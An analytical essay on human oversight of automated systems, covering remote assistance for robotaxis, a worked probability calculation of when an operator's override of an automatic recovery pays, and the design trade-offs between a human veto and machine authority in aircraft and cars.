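The car's message had the strongest influence on whether people stepped in. When the car requested help, people gave it 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left the car alone 94% of the time. Following the message this closely is efficient if the message is right, but it adds little protection if the software has misread the situation. If one person oversaw nine cars that each stopped 30 times an hour without requesting help, stepping in at the other 6% of stops would mean about 16 interventions an hour.

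Bogg and Birrell suggest that the car should send a reassuring message when all is well and no message when the software is unsure. This would make use of people's tendency to act when they hear nothing. However, a broken connection or a failed display would also produce silence, and the design conflicts with Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously. An explicit request for help is easier to distinguish from a fault.

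Watching nine videos for 15 minutes is also much easier than doing it for a whole shift. At nine cars per person, Waymo would need more than 330 people on duty to watch 3,000 cars, nearly five times its present number of agents. They would probably find the work dull, and research on vigilance suggests they would miss things.

### What Markey and the regulators want

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Several called the figure a trade secret, and Waymo also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives. Its cars send requests even when the software could proceed with confidence, and most of these requests need no answer. Futurism quotes the engineer Missy Cummings as saying that companies withhold the figure because it would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are".

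Waymo has a point about raw requests, but that does not justify withholding everything. A regulator could ask how many times per million miles a person's input changed what the car did, how many of those inputs turned out to be wrong and how long the car waited. It could ask Tesla how many times and how far teleoperators drove. Anyone with these figures could calculate the rates that the crash reports cannot provide.

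Markey's report also objects to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote staff and need only a Philippine driving licence. Knowing local road rules matters when the question is about a school bus, and Waymo trains its overseas agents in those rules. It reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the United States. The one wrong answer the NTSB has described came from an agent in Michigan, so a rule about location or licences would not have prevented it. Testing agents on the specific questions they answer, using difficult images and scenes where other traffic is misleading, would address the problem more directly.

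No federal standards for remote staff existed when Markey published the report in March 2026. He urged NHTSA to investigate and began working on legislation. An industry group had issued a good-practice guide in 2023, and Waymo reports that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found in 2025 that Waymo's programme followed the guide. The Austin error came after that audit. An audit of training and procedures can be sound without measuring how often agents are wrong.

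EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new Texas regulations require licensing and emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked first responders. Koopman proposes going further by giving automated drivers penalty points, as human drivers receive, so that repeated violations would force a company to suspend service in the conditions where they occur. A regulator could then stop the cars from driving near school buses without first establishing whether the software or a remote agent had caused each violation.

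## Calculating when an override is worth making

A remote agent looking at a school bus and a pilot whose autopilot has started to climb must each decide whether to leave the automation alone or step in. Either choice can be a mistake, so the better one depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) turned this into a calculation for designers deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The designer needs to know how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how often failures happen, and how much harm wrong decisions would do and how much benefit right ones would bring.

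Suppose 100 failures occur in 100,000 checks. A person misses 20 of them and raises 999 false alarms, while a machine misses 5 and raises 1,998. The machine catches 15 more failures but raises 999 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed failure is more than about 67 times as harmful as a false alarm.

An operator deciding whether to override needs a slightly different calculation, because the machine has already acted and the person may make things worse.

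### The odds at which stepping in pays

Let p be the probability that the automatic recovery is failing. Let s be the probability that a person who overrides a failing recovery saves the situation, and d the probability that a person who overrides a working one ruins it. Assume for now that a working recovery always succeeds if left alone, that a failing one never does, and that all bad outcomes are equally bad.

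If nobody overrides, the chance of a bad outcome is p. If somebody does, it is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)d. Overriding is better when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

p/(1 − p) > d/s

The left side is the odds that the recovery is failing. If s is 0.6 and d is 0.3, the odds must be greater than one to two, so p must be greater than one third.

| Failing recoveries in every 100 | Bad outcomes if nobody overrides | Bad outcomes if somebody always overrides |
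|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 30.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 32 |
| 40 | 40 | 34 |
| 60 | 60 | 36 |

This operator is twice as likely to save a failing recovery as to ruin a working one, but still does more harm than good by overriding a machine that rarely fails. If 2 in 100 recoveries would fail without an override, the operator saves about one and ruins 29.

If 2% of recoveries fail, the odds of failure before anyone has seen anything unusual are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. To raise the odds to 1 to 2, the operator needs evidence that is 24.5 times as likely when a recovery is failing as when it is working. Multiplying the old odds by this figure, called the likelihood ratio, gives the new odds.

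Alarming evidence can have a low likelihood ratio. An F-16 pilot feels much the same violent roll and hard pull whether or not the recovery is working, so the sensation has a ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the pilot's mind. A sign that appears in 90% of failing recoveries and 10% of working ones has a ratio of 9. It raises p from 2% to about 16%, still too low to justify an override. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 62%, which is enough.

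The more reliable the automation, the stronger the evidence a pilot needs to justify an override. If the F-16's system fails once in 560 recoveries, the worst rate that fits its test record, a pilot with the same s and d would need evidence that is about 280 times more likely when the system is failing than when it is working.

### What delay does to the threshold

An operator can wait for better evidence, but a late override is less likely to work. Suppose s halves in the first two seconds and falls to 0.1 after four, while d stays at 0.3.

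| Delay | s | p must exceed | Likelihood ratio needed if 2% of recoveries fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 33% | 24.5 |
| 2 seconds | 0.3 | 50% | 49 |
| 4 seconds | 0.1 | 75% | 147 |

An operator who takes two seconds to gather evidence with a ratio of 60 puts p at 55% and is right to override. But overriding at that point prevents only about 3 bad outcomes in 100 such cases, compared with almost 20 if the operator had had the same evidence at the start.

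Automation can use up this time without the operator noticing. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes an ATR-72 airliner that was collecting ice near Chicago in 1994. The ice made the aircraft tend to turn right, and the autopilot corrected for this until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft then rolled sharply to the right, and the surprised crew could not recover it. They had seen the ice but did not know how much the autopilot was correcting for it, and by the time they had control, s was close to zero.

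In SOHO's 48-hour safe mode, by contrast, s fell so slowly that the operators could have checked a gyroscope at almost no cost.

Switching control also carries a penalty. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) simulated a small drone descending to a target height under either an automatic controller or a simulated human one, which corrected errors faster but carried a higher penalty for use. Over about 1,000 runs, leaving the automation in charge scored 45.6, where lower is better, and leaving the human in charge scored 43.2. Calling in the human whenever the error passed a fixed limit was the worst policy, at 55.3. The best policy, at 40.5, also accounted for the penalty for each switch and the chance that the human would respond, and it switched fewer than two times per run on average.

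The human was simulated with a formula, so the figures have little bearing on real operators. But the result is a reason to be wary of alarms that call a person only because something has drifted out of range. In the companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), overriding was never worthwhile when takeover attempts succeeded too rarely, but was worthwhile at 32 of 40 time steps when they succeeded 90% of the time.

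### When one mistake is much worse than the other

Losses are seldom equal. Let F be the loss when nobody corrects a failing recovery, and W the loss when somebody wrecks a working one. The rule becomes

p/(1 − p) > (d × W)/(s × F)

The US military's safety standard gives an idea of how much the severity of outcomes can differ. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, it puts deaths in its most severe category, along with losses of at least $10 million. The next two categories start at $1 million and $100,000, so each financial threshold is a tenth of the one above it.

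With s and d as before, suppose wrecking a working recovery is 100 times as bad as letting a failing one run. The operator should then override only if p is above 98%. A driver whose car brakes hard on a road that looks empty faces a similar choice, because cancelling a necessary stop may kill a child, while allowing a needless one may lead to a dented bumper.

If the losses are the other way round, an override is worth making once p exceeds 0.5%. There was little benefit in the Cruise car pulling over after the collision, and moving it could kill somebody. If 2% of such manoeuvres go wrong, it is worth stopping them even before anyone sees a sign of trouble.

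### Where the calculation breaks down

An operator does not know p and can't work it out in two seconds. Operators don't know their own s either, since their confidence in their manual control can outlast their skill. Accident reports are a poor source for either figure because, like Tesla's crash reports, they leave out successful interventions. Sheridan and Nadler blame poor design of the combined human-machine system for almost all of the 37 failures they reviewed, which suggests that s and d depend on the controls and displays as much as on the person.

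People can also overestimate the strength of their evidence by counting the same information twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat a machine's recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both draw partly on the same information. In the model, this double counting can make their decisions worse than if they had received no recommendation, even though the recommendation contains useful information.

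The same error can push an operator over the threshold for an override. Suppose a warning light and an odd reading on a display each have a ratio of 9, but both come from one sensor and always appear together. Their combined ratio is still 9, so p is 16%. An operator who multiplies the two ratios gets 62% and overrides a recovery that is probably working. Shared evidence can also mislead in the other direction. On the 737 MAX, the stick shaker and MCAS both responded to the same false angle-of-attack reading, so a pilot could easily have taken one as confirmation of the other.

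The failure rate is also an average over very different situations. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, that evidence of a system's safety holds only for the conditions and faults assumed in producing it. Suppose a system fails in 0.5% of recoveries when its sensors are healthy and in 30% when one is damaged. If a sensor is damaged in 5% of recoveries, the overall failure rate is about 2%.

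Nobody in this example should act on the 2% figure. With healthy sensors, the operator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100 to justify an override, but with a damaged sensor a ratio of 1.2 is enough, so almost any sign of trouble justifies one. A display that shows whether a sensor is damaged may therefore help the operator more than one that explains the recovery.

The calculation is most useful months before an emergency, when designers and trainers have time to estimate ranges for these quantities and turn them into a rule or a control. They then have to decide who should have final authority.

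### The case for a human veto

Many engineers hold that a person should always have final authority over automation. One reason, given by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, is that people are ultimately accountable for how a system performs, so they must be able to stop it, redirect it or control it by hand. The guide comes from MITRE, a US research organisation that advises government agencies.

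The argument works only if the person's veto can affect the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to the outcome in a system shared with a machine. That contribution is often small even when the person has major functions, because they may depend on the machine for information or have little chance of changing the result. People in this position can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame when the system fails.

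Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation making a similar point about weapons, that an operator who reflexively approves every recommended strike exercises little judgement. US defence policy from 2012 accordingly asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance on automated vehicles no longer assumed a human driver. If a person is kept in charge for the sake of accountability, the designer should give that person enough time and independent information to use the authority.

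The other main reason is that people may recognise a situation that the designers never considered. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports some evidence of this among staff who used a computed risk score to screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But screening a call allows much more time for thought than flying a diving aircraft, so the finding supports a veto mainly where decisions are slow.

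### The case for letting the machine decide

The strongest argument against a universal human veto is that some emergencies leave very little time to decide. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) analyses an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and take off if it is above that speed. Near V1, the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin braking. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 150 metres of runway in two seconds.

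Inagaki compared the expected losses when the alert may be false, the pilot may misread or doubt it, and a late decision adds its own loss. Well below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the circumstances. Inagaki also considered replacing the message "Engine failure", which pilots have to interpret, with a plain "Go" or "Abort". In an experiment by Inagaki and two colleagues, shifting authority made decisions more accurate than better displays alone did.

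This developed an older argument from *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995). That paper took into account operators who distrust warnings or misunderstand the situation, and concluded that insisting on human control in every case was unwise.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied similar reasoning to cars. Suppose a computer recognises a dangerous situation 95% of the time and notices 98% of the time that the driver has not braked. If it can brake by itself, it does so in 93% of emergencies. If it only sounds a warning, and drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings, the figure falls to 65%. False activations are equally common in both designs, but needless braking does more harm than a needless sound. The calculation assumes that the computer's two kinds of error are independent.

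Inagaki and Sheridan compare two ways a car can protect a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. "Hard" protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, and "soft" protection stiffens the wheel but lets the driver turn it anyway. Hard protection prevents more collisions. However, in simulator experiments they describe, drivers accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to let the car block a lane change, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people welcome a machine that does what they failed to do, but not one that stops them from doing what they want. This reluctance would be more reasonable with a real computer, which does make mistakes.

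The need to coordinate is a separate argument, and it holds even when there is time to think. At Überlingen, a pilot who did not know that the other crew had the opposite advisory would have greatly underestimated d.

Shifting authority between person and machine has its own risks. Inagaki reports an experiment in which very frequent switching between manual and automatic control disrupted performance, and warns that operators may be surprised when a complicated rule triggers the change. A rule based on airspeed avoids much of this surprise, because a pilot can learn it and anticipate the switch. A rule based on the computer's estimate of the pilot's workload would be much harder to predict. If pilots must request help themselves, those under the heaviest load have the least attention to spare for managing automation.

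Two papers focus more on whether an intervention is workable than on who is formally in charge. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sorts interventions into six levels of mental effort. The lowest mainly requires the person to monitor the situation and decide when the automation should resume. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) scores a system on who decides, how well people can override it and how quickly they can detect a failure, then uses the worst of the three scores. An excellent stop button therefore doesn't raise the score of a system whose remote staff learn of a problem too late, as Cruise's did. Neither paper settles where authority should lie, but both offer criteria that designers can test.

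### Five designs compared

| Design | Example | Effect on the calculation | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited override | F-16 pilots in the 1998 tests could pull harder or cancel a recovery, but not roll the aircraft during it | Lowers d by removing the riskiest inputs | Emergencies that last seconds and have one reliable escape | A pilot can correct a faulty recovery only by cancelling it |
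| Precedence rule | Airline pilots follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it | Makes the choice in advance, so that nobody has to estimate p | Several people who must act on one plan | People may not obey, or may have evidence that the machine lacks |
| Enforced waiting | A spacecraft stays in safe mode until its operators finish set checks, a lock that SOHO did not have | Gives operators time to improve their estimate of p | Stable states in which s falls slowly | The danger may grow during the wait |
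| Advice only | Waymo's agents suggest a path that the software may reject | Lowers d when the software rejects bad advice, but lowers s when it rejects good advice | A stopped vehicle that lacks one fact | The software may be unable to check the answer |
| Full disconnection | 737 MAX pilots cut power to the stabiliser motor | Raises s when the automation is at fault, but can also raise d | False data in a machine that people can control by hand | The person inherits whatever state the automation has left |

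The difference between a full disconnection and a limited override can decide whether people should have an override at all. Take 1,000 recoveries, of which 20 are failing, and suppose that operators step in on 70% of the failing ones. With full disconnection, an s of 0.6 and a d of 0.3, they save 8.4 recoveries on average. They do more good than harm only if they also override fewer than 2.9% of the 980 working ones. (70% is 24.5 times 2.9%, the same ratio as before.)

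Suppose the designers limit the override so that s drops to 0.5 and d drops to 0.05. The operators save only 7 failing recoveries, but they can needlessly override up to 14% of the working ones before the harm outweighs the benefit. Operators under stress will make some needless overrides, so the limited design is safer in this case, even though it gives them less power to correct a real failure.

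The balance shifts towards full disconnection if failures become common. If 300 of the 1,000 recoveries were failing and operators needlessly overrode 10% of the rest, full disconnection would prevent a net 105 bad outcomes and the limited override about 102. A designer can offer both types of override, as on the F-16. The control that cancels the recovery should be easy to reach but hard to operate by accident, and pilots need to practise using it on a recovery that is going wrong.
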